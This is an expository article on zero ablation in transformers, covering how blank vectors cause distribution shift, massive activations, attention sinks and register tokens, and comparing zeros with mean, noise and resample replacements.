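# Zero-vector and out-of-distribution input tests for neural networks

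## Why can a failure on a blank input have two explanations?

Ablation means replacing a value inside a neural network while it runs to see what depends on that value. Researchers who study how trained networks work use it to find the parts that matter for a task, and engineers use similar measurements to choose which parts to remove to make a model smaller. The simplest replacement is a vector of zeros. Zero ablation requires no extra data, and the reasoning behind it seems straightforward: if zeroing a part lowers performance, the network must have needed what that part supplied.

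Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The intact model scored 30.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition with 30 problems. The researchers then set to zero the outputs of roughly five to ten attention heads (a type of component explained below), which they had picked for their part in answering trivia questions. The score dropped to 0, as did the scores on three further benchmarks of mathematics and science. Zeroing the heads that they had linked to mathematical reasoning lowered the same model's score by only 3.4 points. The drop to 0 therefore does not show, by itself, that the trivia heads held information vital to mathematical reasoning.

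The trivia heads may still have carried something that every task requires, in which case the collapse reflects lost information. Distribution shift could also explain the collapse. The later parts of the model had never received zeros from those heads during training, so everything after that point was liable to go wrong, whatever the heads had carried. Both explanations predict a collapse, so we cannot tell from the collapse alone which is correct. Park and colleagues treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal, and do not claim to have measured the heads' normal effect.

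A score that doesn't fall after zeroing is ambiguous too. In a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, zeroing the trivia heads left the examination score at 50.0%, against 40.0% for the intact model. Perhaps zeros disrupt the larger model less, or perhaps other heads took over the function of the zeroed ones. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes "backup heads" that become active when an experimenter disables the head that normally does a job, which makes the disabled head look less important than it is.

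### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments in text and small square patches in images, and converts each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on the model keeps one running vector per token. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at a given depth the token's hidden state. Each layer computes an update from the hidden states and adds it to them. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write this as

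$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the hidden states after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ for the update that the layer computes. Two kinds of component produce the update: attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each token's vector separately. The vector that any such part outputs for a given input is its activation. Activations change from input to input, whereas the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends.

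A network's training distribution is the range of values it processed during training and how often each occurred. The term applies to internal values as well as to input text or images. An MLP near the end of a model has its own distribution of incoming hidden states, and training adjusted its weights to give useful outputs for those. Training did not determine what the MLP should output for a hidden state far outside that range.

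Zeroing one component can disrupt later ones because every component adds its output to a shared residual stream, and every later component takes its input from that stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) argues that zeroing a component with no role in a task could therefore push later components out of distribution, including some that do have a role. This may be what happened with the trivia heads, though Park and colleagues did not test it.

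### Where an experimenter can write a zero

Experimenters describe different operations as "zeroing" or "blanking" an input. They commonly write the zero in one of five places, which differ in how much of the network's information survives.

- The pixels of an image. Zero usually means black, a colour that occurs in ordinary photographs. If the software has already subtracted the average colour, zero means a patch of that average colour instead. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, caution that removing parts of an image itself shifts the input distribution.
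- A token's embedding. The zero enters before the first layer, so the whole network computes from it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, include token embeddings in their list of things to ablate, next to single neurons, attention heads and entire layers.
- A token's hidden state. This erases everything that earlier layers have accumulated for that token. Later layers would normally begin to refill the vector, and an experimenter who wants to prevent this has to repeat the zeroing. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, did so after every block of the networks they studied.
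- The output of one component, such as an attention head. The sum in the residual stream lacks one term, but the contributions of all other components remain. Park and colleagues zeroed heads in this way.
- The weights. A zeroed weight stays zero for every token of every input, and the component goes on producing outputs, only different ones.

A result from one of these places does not carry over to another, because how unusual a zero is depends on where it appears. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), a study that damages language models by zeroing weights, compared zeros with the average value of the weights. The two replacements changed the model's next-word predictions by almost the same amount, since the average was tiny compared with the weights it replaced. Zero is therefore close to a typical value for a single weight, though the comparison does not rule out that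 the damaged weights produce unusual activations. For whole hidden states, Parodi and colleagues judge zero vectors implausible compared with the activations that normally occupy the positions they zeroed.

### What to put there instead

Studies commonly replace a component's activation in one of four ways. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset. Resample ablation, also called shuffling, uses the component's activation on another input chosen at random. Matched noise uses random values with the same mean and variance as the real activations.

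*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, points out that mean ablation inserts one average activation, while resample ablation inserts many real ones and averages their effects. The average activation used in mean ablation may not resemble any activation that ever occurred in the network.

The main objection to zero is that it has no special meaning as an activation, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled. A network does not treat zero as "no signal" unless training happened to make it do so. Suppose that one entry of a component's output always lies between 90 and 110, so that only its variation within that range carries information about the input. Replacing the entry with either 100 or 0 removes this variation, but 0 also gives later layers a value far outside the range they normally receive. *Circuit Breaking*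 (2023) makes the same point about real models, where a zero can be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal to the components that receive it.

Researchers still use zero ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for its main experiments, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, and repeats the experiments with mean ablation as a check. One reason for using zero is that a good average requires a reference dataset whose examples correspond position by position, which is hard to build from mathematics problems of varying length and wording. In a pilot with the mean ablation they could manage, Park and colleagues compared two sets of five heads, one linked to reasoning and one to the base model. Ablating either set lowered a score from about 60 to about 50, so the pilot did little to distinguish them.

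Setting a unit to zero can also do less damage than setting it to its average value. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) warned that fixing a unit at a value far from its usual range would probably damage performance drastically, but in the image networks it studied, zeros did significantly less damage than averages. A plausible reason is that many image networks contain units that output exactly zero whenever their input is negative, so later layers receive zeros all the time. Some training methods also deliberately expose a network to zeros. According to *The Hydra Effect*, zero ablation is typically out-of-distribution for networks trained without layer dropout or stochastic depth, two techniques that switch off layers at random during training. Whether zero is an unusual value therefore depends on the network and the place in it, so an experimenter has to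 check.

### Content and constants

The two explanations are easier to keep apart with a narrow definition of content. Here content means information about the particular input: which word came before, which animal is in the picture. Li and Janson use the same idea when they separate the harm of deleting such information from the harm of "spoofing", in which the replacement value itself misleads later computation. Park and colleagues express the distinction in a formula. They split the vector $a(x)$ that an attention head writes for input $x$ into two parts,

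$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the head's average output and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from that average for this input. Content can only reside in $\delta(x)$, because $\mu$ is the same for every input. Mean ablation removes $\delta(x)$ and keeps $\mu$. Zero ablation removes both, so its damage includes the loss of a constant that may have been important to the network without conveying anything about the input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes mean and resample ablation in similar terms: they delete what varies across the dataset and preserve what is constant across it. The choice of dataset therefore matters. If every example is an English sentence, for instance, the fact that the text is English belongs to the constant part and survives.

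Sun and colleagues found a constant of this kind in LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta. In each short passage they examined, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in a hidden state were far larger than the rest. The researchers call these massive activations. The largest averaged about 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, while the typical magnitude was 0.2. When the researchers set these few numbers to zero at one early layer and let the rest of the computation continue, average accuracy over five question-answering and common-sense benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized entries did not reduce performance.

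When Sun and colleagues replaced the same four numbers with their averages over 100 text sequences instead of zeros, accuracy was 68.94%. The exact values on a given input made practically no difference, so the numbers carry almost no information about that input. LLaMA2-7B still needs them to be near their usual size, and zero is about 18 standard deviations from the usual size of the largest one. Parodi and colleagues report a similar gap between zeros and more ordinary replacements for register tokens, which are extra positions in some vision transformers that correspond to no part of the image.

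The LLaMA2 result does not hold for every language model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the intervention on a wide range of models and measured perplexity, a score for next-word prediction where lower is better. Zeroing the massive activations raised Mistral-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.99 to about 26 million, but Falcon-2-11B's rose only from 4.91 to 5.28 and Phi-4's from 6.08 to 6.23. Setting the activations to their average values instead left the perplexity of all three unchanged. Owen and colleagues could not identify a clear property that separates the fragile models from the robust ones. An extreme change to an internal value can therefore do little harm, so the fact that a zero is unusual is not enough to show that distribution shift caused a given failure.

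A similar doubt applies to replacements other than zero. Kousar and Zia raise it for mean ablation in image models, where replacing an output with its average still moves the residual stream some distance. Certain positions in a network may be fragile to any movement of that size, regardless of what the component had computed.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists faced this problem long before researchers began ablating transformers. They infer what a brain area does from what an animal or patient can no longer do after damage to it. Parodi and colleagues draw the parallel, noting that damage spreads through connected circuits, so the deficits make functions look more localised than they are.

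Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a device that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor of early Apple and Atari machines, which has 3,510 transistors. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's "behaviours". They disabled one transistor at a time and recorded whether the processor could still start each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 transistors stopped only one game when disabled.

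Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor only Donkey Kong requires is a Donkey Kong transistor, although this is the usual logic of lesion studies. The transistors form simple circuits, such as those that add two binary digits, and one game may depend on a given circuit at start-up while another does not. The lesion shows that the transistor is involved but not what it computes, and the pattern is unlikely to hold for a fourth game. A microprocessor has no training distribution, so this limit would remain even if a researcher found a replacement value that was in-distribution for every network. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation, because a failure would then point to one function.

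## What does a transformer do with a vector of zeros?

A transformer puts a vector of zeros through the same arithmetic as any other vector, and the result depends on the model's design and on the other tokens in the sequence. Suppose an experimenter overwrites one token's hidden state with zeros just before a layer and lets the model run on from there. The effect is easiest to follow in the Llama family of language models, whose design has strongly influenced other open models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations of a Llama layer. They contain no biases, which are learned constants that some models add to a result whatever the input. The layer applies attention and then the MLP. Each step normalises the hidden state, computes an update from the normalised vector, and adds the update to the hidden state.

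### Normalisation

Normalisation brings every token's vector to a standard size, so that attention and the MLP receive inputs on a similar scale. Llama models use a method called RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of its number of entries, $d$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

This formula would divide by zero for a zero vector. Software avoids that by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, so the output is again a vector of zeros. The model also multiplies each entry by a learned gain, which leaves zeros unchanged.

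GPT-2 and many other models use an older method, LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean $m$ of the entries, divides by their standard deviation $s$, multiplies by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(h)=\gamma\,\frac{h-m}{s}+\beta.$$

For a zero vector, the first term is zero and only $\beta$ remains. Attention in such a model therefore receives $\beta$ instead of the zeros, and $\beta$ is the same for every blanked token at that layer. Training adjusted $\beta$ to work with the first term, and the model may never have processed $\beta$ alone.

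Position encodings added to token vectors and biases inside the MLP also turn a zero vector into a non-zero one, according to *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* (Gong, 2026). Llama models instead encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention step, which leaves a zero vector unchanged. Writing the same zeros into GPT-2 and a Llama model can therefore give the next component quite different inputs.

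### The weight that attention gives to a zero

Each attention head multiplies the normalised vectors by learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value for every token. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the key of each token it may draw on. The result of each comparison is a score called a logit, the dot product of the query and the key divided by a fixed number. A function called softmax then turns the logits $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into positive weights that add up to one:

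$$w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_t e^{s_t}}.$$

The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

In a bias-free model, the blanked token has a key of zeros, so its attention logit is 0 for every query. The token still receives some attention weight because $e^0=1$. It adds 1 to the softmax denominator, and its share of the weight depends on the other logits.

An attention mask does exclude a token. It adds minus infinity to the token's logit before the softmax, and $e^{-\infty}=0$, so the token gets no attention weight. Llama models use such a mask to stop each token from attending to later ones. The table below compares masking with blanking for a head that can attend to three real tokens and one blanked token.

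| Logits of the three real tokens | Operation on the fourth token | Weights of the real tokens | Weight of the fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −1 | Mask | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% | 0% |
| 2, 1, −1 | Zero vector | 64.4%, 23.7%, 3.2% | 8.7% |
| −3, −3, −3 | Mask | 33.3% each | 0% |
| −3, −3, −3 | Zero vector | 4.3% each | 87.0% |

Gong derives that the zero vector multiplies each real token's weight by $Z/(Z+1)$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{s}$ over the real tokens. The blanked token's own value is also zero, so it adds nothing to the head's output, and the whole output shrinks by the same factor. The output falls to 91% of its masked size in the first case and to 13% in the second. With $n$ blanked tokens the factor is $Z/(Z+n)$, so blanking many positions weakens attention more than blanking one.

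The case with negative logits may be more realistic for some models. Sun and colleagues averaged the logits over all heads in each layer of LLaMA2-7B and found that many were negative in the layers after massive activations appear. Only the tokens with massive activations had slightly positive logits, and they received most of the attention. A blanked token with a logit of 0 would therefore have a higher logit than the ordinary tokens in those layers, though this is inferred from averages and individual heads will differ.

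### From zeros to a full-sized state

The blanked token also has a query of zeros, which gives a logit of 0 with every key, so every head spreads its attention evenly over the permitted positions. If the blanked token is the fourth in the sequence, each of the four positions gets 25%, and the head's output is the sum of the value vectors of the three real tokens divided by four. The model adds this output to the hidden state, which stops being zero halfway through the first layer.

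The unweighted average of the preceding context may be small, because values that point in different directions partly cancel. Normalisation rescales it before the MLP, so the MLP processes it at the same scale as any other input. For example, RMSNorm turns a state with entries 0.03, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.02 into roughly 1.41, −0.47, 0.94 and 0.94, and would return the same result for a state a hundred times larger. An experimenter who zeroes a hidden state once and lets the model continue is therefore testing the effect of this average in later layers. Zeroing the state again after every layer prevents it from refilling, but every later layer's attention step then includes a token with a logit of 0.

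The equations imply one exception, the first token in a Llama model, which can attend only to itself. If its state is zero, its value vector is also zero, so attention adds nothing. The MLP has no biases, so it returns zeros too, and the state stays at zero through all remaining layers. This is a particular problem at the first position, as explained below.

### Zero tokens in small trained models

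Gong measured these effects in very small transformers, with two layers, 32 entries per hidden state and four heads, that processed rows of tables instead of text. The five datasets were small, standard ones, such as measurements of iris flowers and images of handwritten digits. Gong trained a model on each dataset from three random starting points, appended one or four tokens made of zeros to the input at test time, and compared the predictions with those for the original input.

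The appended tokens did not stay at zero. After the second layer, their largest entry was between 1.83 and 7.42, depending on the run. The root-mean-square change in predictions averaged 0.074 with one zero token and 0.218 with four. These figures don't measure whether the predictions got worse.

Gong compared standard attention with a modified form, called OAttention, which gives each token a presence score

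$$p=\frac{\lVert h\rVert^2}{\tau+\lVert h\rVert^2},$$

where $\tau$ is a small positive number. The score is exactly 0 for a zero vector and close to 1 for a vector of ordinary length. OAttention multiplies each token's term in the softmax by that token's score, so a zero token adds 0 to the denominator instead of 1. It also multiplies the output that a token receives by the token's own score, so a zero token gathers nothing. With OAttention the appended tokens stayed at exactly zero, and predictions moved by only 0.00004 with one token and 0.00016 with four. In these models, then, nearly all of the shift under standard attention came from the way attention handles zeros.

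Changing attention alone does not keep inserted zero tokens at zero when the rest of the model contains constants. In another experiment on the same datasets, Gong inserted the zeros during training, before the model added its position encodings, and kept an ordinary LayerNorm and MLP with biases. The largest entry in an inserted token was 7.982 with standard attention and 7.983 with OAttention. The inserted tokens stayed at zero only when Gong scaled the position encodings, the normalisation and the MLP by the same presence score.

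Gong also added OAttention to TabPFN v3, a larger pretrained model for tables, without retraining it. The average prediction error rose by 0.088% across 18 runs on six datasets. A pretrained model can therefore keep almost all of its accuracy when its attention treats an exact zero as absent. Nobody appears to have shown this for a large language model, however, and the result depends on the scale of $\tau$. When $\tau$ was 1 instead of 0.00000001 and the score was also applied to the other components, the average error rose by 47% because the score weakened ordinary tokens too.

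### Constants that a zero deletes

A blanked token can do harm because it lacks values the model needs, as well as because it takes attention weight. For example, zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, described earlier, ruined the model's accuracy, while setting them to their averages did not. The intact model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 5.47. It became too large for the software to represent after zeroing, but was still 5.47 with the averages. When Sun and colleagues repeated the test on LLaMA2-13B, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729 with zeros and stayed at 4.88 with averages.

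Normalisation helps to explain why so few activations have such a large effect. The two largest massive activations in LLaMA2-7B average about 2,557 and −1,507. If both occur in one hidden state of 4,096 entries, they account for nearly all of its length of about 2,970. RMSNorm then reduces them to roughly 55 and −33 and shrinks an ordinary entry of 0.2 to about 0.004, so the normalised vector is almost the same for every input. If an experimenter sets the two large entries to zero, the length drops to that of the ordinary entries, which changes every other entry that the next component receives. The 0.2 could come out near 1, more than two hundred times larger than before. This calculation ignores the learned gains and assumes that 0.2 is typical of all remaining entries, so the true factor may be well below this.

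Sun and colleagues traced the near-constant vector through attention. The tokens that hold massive activations attract most of the weight, and they add almost the same vector to the output of every token that attends to them. That vector changes little from one input to the next. In effect, the model uses these tokens to store a bias that its equations otherwise lack. When the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each head, massive activations did not develop. Owen and colleagues found the same for GPT-2 but not for a Llama model with one billion parameters, in which the largest activation was 1,512 with the extra key and value and 1,416 without.

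Three papers from 2026 examine how the constant arises. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early steps, usually MLPs, write the massive activations into the residual stream, and that one or a few late steps cancel them by adding values of opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B the MLP of the second layer writes them. That MLP behaves approximately like

$$\text{output}_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2,$$

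where $\tilde h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a particular direction and $\lambda_k$ is very large for a few entries $k$ only. An input that points along $s$ therefore produces huge values in all of those entries at once. The steps in between typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the massive activations. If an experimenter deletes the constant in the middle of the network, later layers are thus unlikely to restore it. A first token blanked before the second layer would never acquire it at all, since the formula returns zero for a zero input.

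Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also trace the onset to a single layer, the seventh in the model Qwen3-4B. From there, the first token's hidden state points in nearly the same direction for any input. They also found that weakening this constant can slightly improve performance. Masking some of the entries that carry it into attention, without retraining, raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 53.77% to 54.32%. Removing part of the constant is evidently much less disruptive than removing all of it.

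The origin of massive activations is not settled. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), one entry in the MLP's input controls them, and they appear once that entry is large enough (or, in some models, small enough). The same paper finds that an explanation from earlier in 2026 holds for only a few models.

The damage from zeroing varies between models. The table gives more results from Owen and colleagues for perplexity on Wikipedia text.

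| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |

The averages left perplexity unchanged in every row, so the models differ only in how badly they perform without the constant. Owen and colleagues noticed a weak pattern in which models tend to be fragile if their massive activations rise steeply in the first layers, stay level and fall steeply at the end. Gemma-7B is an exception because it is extremely fragile but its activations also spike in the last layer. Even two sizes of Gemma-2 differ widely, so a zero that is harmless in one model may do harm in a closely related one.

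Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, removed the constant at its source by zeroing the weights leading into five units inside the early MLP, the ones that respond most strongly to the token marking the start of a text. In Llama-3.1-405B these weights make up about 0.00004% of the model, yet average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 81.3% to 38.1%. In Llama-3-8B it fell from 73.0% to 39.4%. When they instead zeroed the weights into all the other units in the same MLP, they removed far more weights, but Llama-3-8B still reached 71.0%.

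The Gemma-2 models lost almost no accuracy in these tests, even when Oh and colleagues zeroed all the weights into the units of that MLP. This seems to conflict with the jump in perplexity that Owen and colleagues measured for Gemma-2-2B. However, Oh and colleagues zeroed weights and measured accuracy, while Owen and colleagues zeroed hidden states and measured perplexity. Either difference could explain the discrepancy.

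### Starting tokens and attention sinks

In many models the constant is in the first token or the first few tokens. The damage from removing them came to light in attempts to save memory. A language model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes too much memory for a long text. An obvious remedy is to keep only the most recent keys and values, but *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed that models can collapse as soon as those of the first tokens are dropped.

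The researchers tested Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book with a cache that held 1,024 tokens. Keeping only the most recent 1,024 tokens gave a perplexity of 5,158, while keeping the book's first four tokens and the most recent 1,020 gave 5.40. They considered two explanations. Either the meaning of the first four tokens still mattered thousands of words later, or the model needed tokens at the starting positions, whatever they were. Replacing the four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so almost all of the collapse without the first tokens came from losing the starting positions rather than the words in them.

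Xiao and colleagues call such tokens attention sinks. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head must assign weight even when no token is relevant. Training leads it to put that weight on the first tokens, which nearly every later token can attend to. Dropping them removes a large part of the softmax denominator, so the weight shifts to recent tokens that would normally have received little, and the head's output changes.

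Masking tokens would have the same effect as dropping them, because it also removes their terms from the softmax denominator. Masking avoids the attention weight that a zero vector takes, but it can still push a model out of distribution if the masked position served as an attention sink. The severity again depends on the model. With none of the first tokens kept, perplexity on a longer collection of books was 3,360 for Llama-2-7B, 460 for MPT-7B, 21.6 for Pythia-12B and 17.9 for Falcon-7B. Restoring the first four tokens brought it to between 9.6 and 15.0 for all four models.

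The effect on question answering was just as large. Llama-2-70B-Chat answered 91.29% of the questions in a science test correctly when it received them one at a time. When the questions came in a continuous stream and the model kept only recent tokens, it answered 0.12% correctly. Keeping the first four tokens as well raised this to 91.37%. From the first two figures alone, a researcher might conclude that the early tokens contained nearly everything the model needed to answer.

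Attention sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that neither requires the other. They suppressed massive activations by changing the normalisation, and the attention sinks remained. They also report that a model can do without either one and predict text equally well. Current models therefore depend on a constant that zeros can delete because of how developers design and train them, and models with a different design need not depend on one.

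### When zero is a familiar value

A vector of zeros is an ordinary input to a transformer if it appeared often enough in training, in the same place and form. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter language model with an extra 1 in the denominator of every attention softmax, which is equivalent to adding a permanent token whose key and value are all zeros. When the first four tokens were kept in the cache, the model's perplexity was 18.01, compared with 18.05 for a model with standard attention, so the extra token did no harm to a model trained with it. The model still needed an attention sink, however, because its perplexity rose to 29,214 when none of the starting tokens were kept.

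Gong trained small models on tabular data with one, two or four extra columns of zeros and tested them with the same columns. With standard attention, accuracy on handwritten digits was 92.0% without zero columns and 91.9% with each number of them, and accuracy on two other datasets did not change. On the iris data, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 93.3% with four columns, but the test set has only 30 flowers, so the increase is two more correct answers. Standard attention still gave weight to the zeros, but the models' other weights could adjust to this during training.

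Dropout is a common training method that sets randomly chosen values to zero at each step so that a network does not come to depend on any one of them. This exposes the network to scattered zeros, but practically never to a hidden state made up entirely of zeros. If dropout independently zeroes each of 4,096 entries with a probability of 10%, the probability that it zeroes all of them at once is $10^{-4096}$. Methods that switch off whole components during training are closer to zero ablation of a component's output.

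Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B by training a small add-on while keeping the original weights fixed. During training they applied dropout to the weights behind massive activations, zeroing them at random, often at first and then less and less. Afterwards they zeroed the weights into the three most important units. The average score fell from about 76% to 72.7% for the model trained with dropout, and to 40.3% for a model fine-tuned without it. With another type of add-on, dropout helped much less (47.7% against 40.4%), so exposure to zeros does not guarantee robustness. The experiment does not show whether the add-on made later layers tolerate the missing constant or learned to supply it by another route.

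Zeros are also routine after ReLU units, which output exactly zero whenever their input is negative. The MLPs in Llama models use a smoother function that rarely gives an exact zero, though many of its outputs are close to it. But a value that is common for a unit in general can be very unusual for it on a particular token. Oh and colleagues disabled five units in the Llama models by zeroing their weights, which makes each unit output exactly zero. That output would be unremarkable for most units on most tokens, but on the token that starts the text, these five units normally produce the largest values in the whole MLP.

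Developers sometimes train a model with a special vector, called a null embedding, that stands for a missing input. This vector is usually learned and has non-zero entries, so replacing it with zeros would give the model an input it wasn't trained on, unless the developers also used a vector of zeros for missing inputs during training. Gong warns against treating a learned mask token as empty, since it can carry information, such as the fact that something is missing at that position. Similarly, a zero in a table can be a real measurement.

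## Which replacements remove content without giving the model a strange input?

An ideal replacement would carry no information about the current input and would resemble the values that later layers received in training. The dataset mean, matched noise and values from another input each meet these conditions only in part. Suppose that two entries of an activation are both 10 for half of the inputs and both −10 for the other half. Their mean is (0, 0), which never occurs. Noise with the same mean and variance might produce (7, −12), but the two entries are always equal in real activations. Another input supplies (10, 10) or (−10, −10), which are both real activations, but half of the time it supplies the wrong one and gives later layers false information about the current input.

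Token removal needs no replacement value because the experimenter takes the position out of the sequence, but this changes the sequence itself.

| Method | What it keeps | What it destroys | Where it can still be strange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | The average of each entry | All variation between inputs, including variance and correlations | The average may resemble no real activation, and its length never exceeds the average length of the real ones |
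| Matched noise | The mean and variance of each entry | Correlations between entries, and the match with the input | Entries occur in combinations that the network never produces |
| Value from another input | Mean, variance, correlations and real structure within the activation | The match with the current input | A real value appears in the wrong context and brings content from the other input |
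| Token removal | The starting vectors and positions of all other tokens | Everything at the removed position, including constants | The sequence is shorter and attention shifts to the remaining tokens |

These differences matter less when the activation varies less across inputs. If it is nearly constant, the mean, the noise and another input's value are all close to the original, so none of them is strange.

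### Register tokens in DINO vision transformers

Parodi and colleagues compared zeros with the mean, noise and shuffling on register tokens. A vision transformer usually has a class token in addition to its patch tokens. The class token corresponds to no part of the image and gathers information about the whole image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how training turns some patches of plain background into outlier tokens with very large values, which hold information about the whole image instead of their own patch. Registers are extra tokens that developers add during training to take over this role. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes them as placeholders in which the model can compute without modifying the image tokens.

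*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports that registers added to a finished model, with no further training, worked about as well as registers present from the start. This result already gave reason to doubt this account, which implies that registers hold important information about each image.

Parodi and colleagues studied DINOv2 and DINOv3, two families of image models that learn from pictures without labels. They tested DINOv2 with and without four registers, and DINOv3, which always has four. Each model came in a small size with 21 million parameters (ViT-S) and a larger one with 86 million (ViT-B), both with 12 blocks, as the layers of these models are called. The researchers left the weights fixed and used the output of the last block for four tasks:

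- Classification. A linear classifier sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories, with 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.
- Segmentation. A linear classifier assigns each patch to one of 21 classes, such as "dog" or "background". The dataset, Pascal VOC 2012, has 1,464 training and 1,449 test images, and the score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions.
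- Correspondence. The features have to match patches between two altered versions of the same picture, over 2,000 pairs. A further test used 12,234 pairs of real photographs.
- Retrieval. The features have to find another version of the same picture among 2,000 images.

The researchers replaced the registers after every block. They calculated a separate mean for each layer from 5,000 images, though 100 images gave almost the same accuracy. They drew the noise to match the mean and variance of each entry at each layer. For shuffling, they exchanged registers between the images in a batch and reshuffled them at every layer. An image could therefore receive one picture's registers after the fifth block and another's after the sixth, so the values were real but their sequence across blocks did not come from any single image.

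The table gives the results for the small models in percent.

| Registers | DINOv3: classification | DINOv3: segmentation | DINOv3: correspondence | DINOv2: classification | DINOv2: segmentation | DINOv2: correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62.0 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 67.3 | 71.3 | 69.1 |
| Zeros | 25.4 | 47.6 | 57.8 | 48.4 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Mean | 62.1 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 67.0 | 71.6 | 68.8 |
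| Matched noise | 62.0 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 67.0 | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Shuffled | 62.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 67.8 | 71.2 | 68.5 |

Zeros lowered DINOv3's scores by 36.6 points in classification and 30.9 in segmentation, while no other replacement changed any score by more than 0.6 points. The larger models showed the same pattern. The larger DINOv3's classification score fell from 73.3% to 36.8% with zeros and was 73.4% with each of the other three replacements.

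Sun and colleagues had obtained a similar result two years earlier. They fixed all four registers of DINOv2 to their averages over 10,000 images, at every layer, in models of four sizes. ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest model and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. They concluded that registers act as learned constants, like the massive activations in language models. In the largest model, only one of the four registers had massive activations, and it received most of the class token's attention. Zeroing that register therefore deletes a constant, as zeroing massive activations does in LLaMA2-7B.

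### Checks on the register result

Parodi and colleagues also measured how much each replacement changed the network's attention weights, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of weights are identical. Over 1,000 images, the divergence in the last layer of the small DINOv3 was 0.18 with zeros and 0.001 with the mean. With zeros, it started at 0 in the first layer and grew from layer to layer. The mean removes the same information about the image as zeros do but hardly changed attention, so lost content cannot account for most of the change under zeros.

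The retrieval results support this conclusion. Zeroing the registers of the small DINOv2 lowered its retrieval score by only 0.6 points, but its classification score by 18.9. The network's output still contained enough information to pick out one image among 2,000, but the classifier could not use that output as well as before. Retrieval may be the easier task, since two versions of one picture share many details that do little to identify its category.

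In another check, the researchers zeroed four randomly chosen patch tokens instead of the four registers. Classification fell by at most 1 point in the small models and 2.3 points in the larger ones, so four zero vectors do not cause a large drop at every position. Patches are an imperfect comparison, though, because DINOv3 has 196 of them and neighbouring patches often contain similar information. The four registers together also receive 29.1% of the class token's attention in the last layer of the small DINOv3, far more than four average patches would. The check shows that register positions are unusually sensitive to zeros, but it does not show why.

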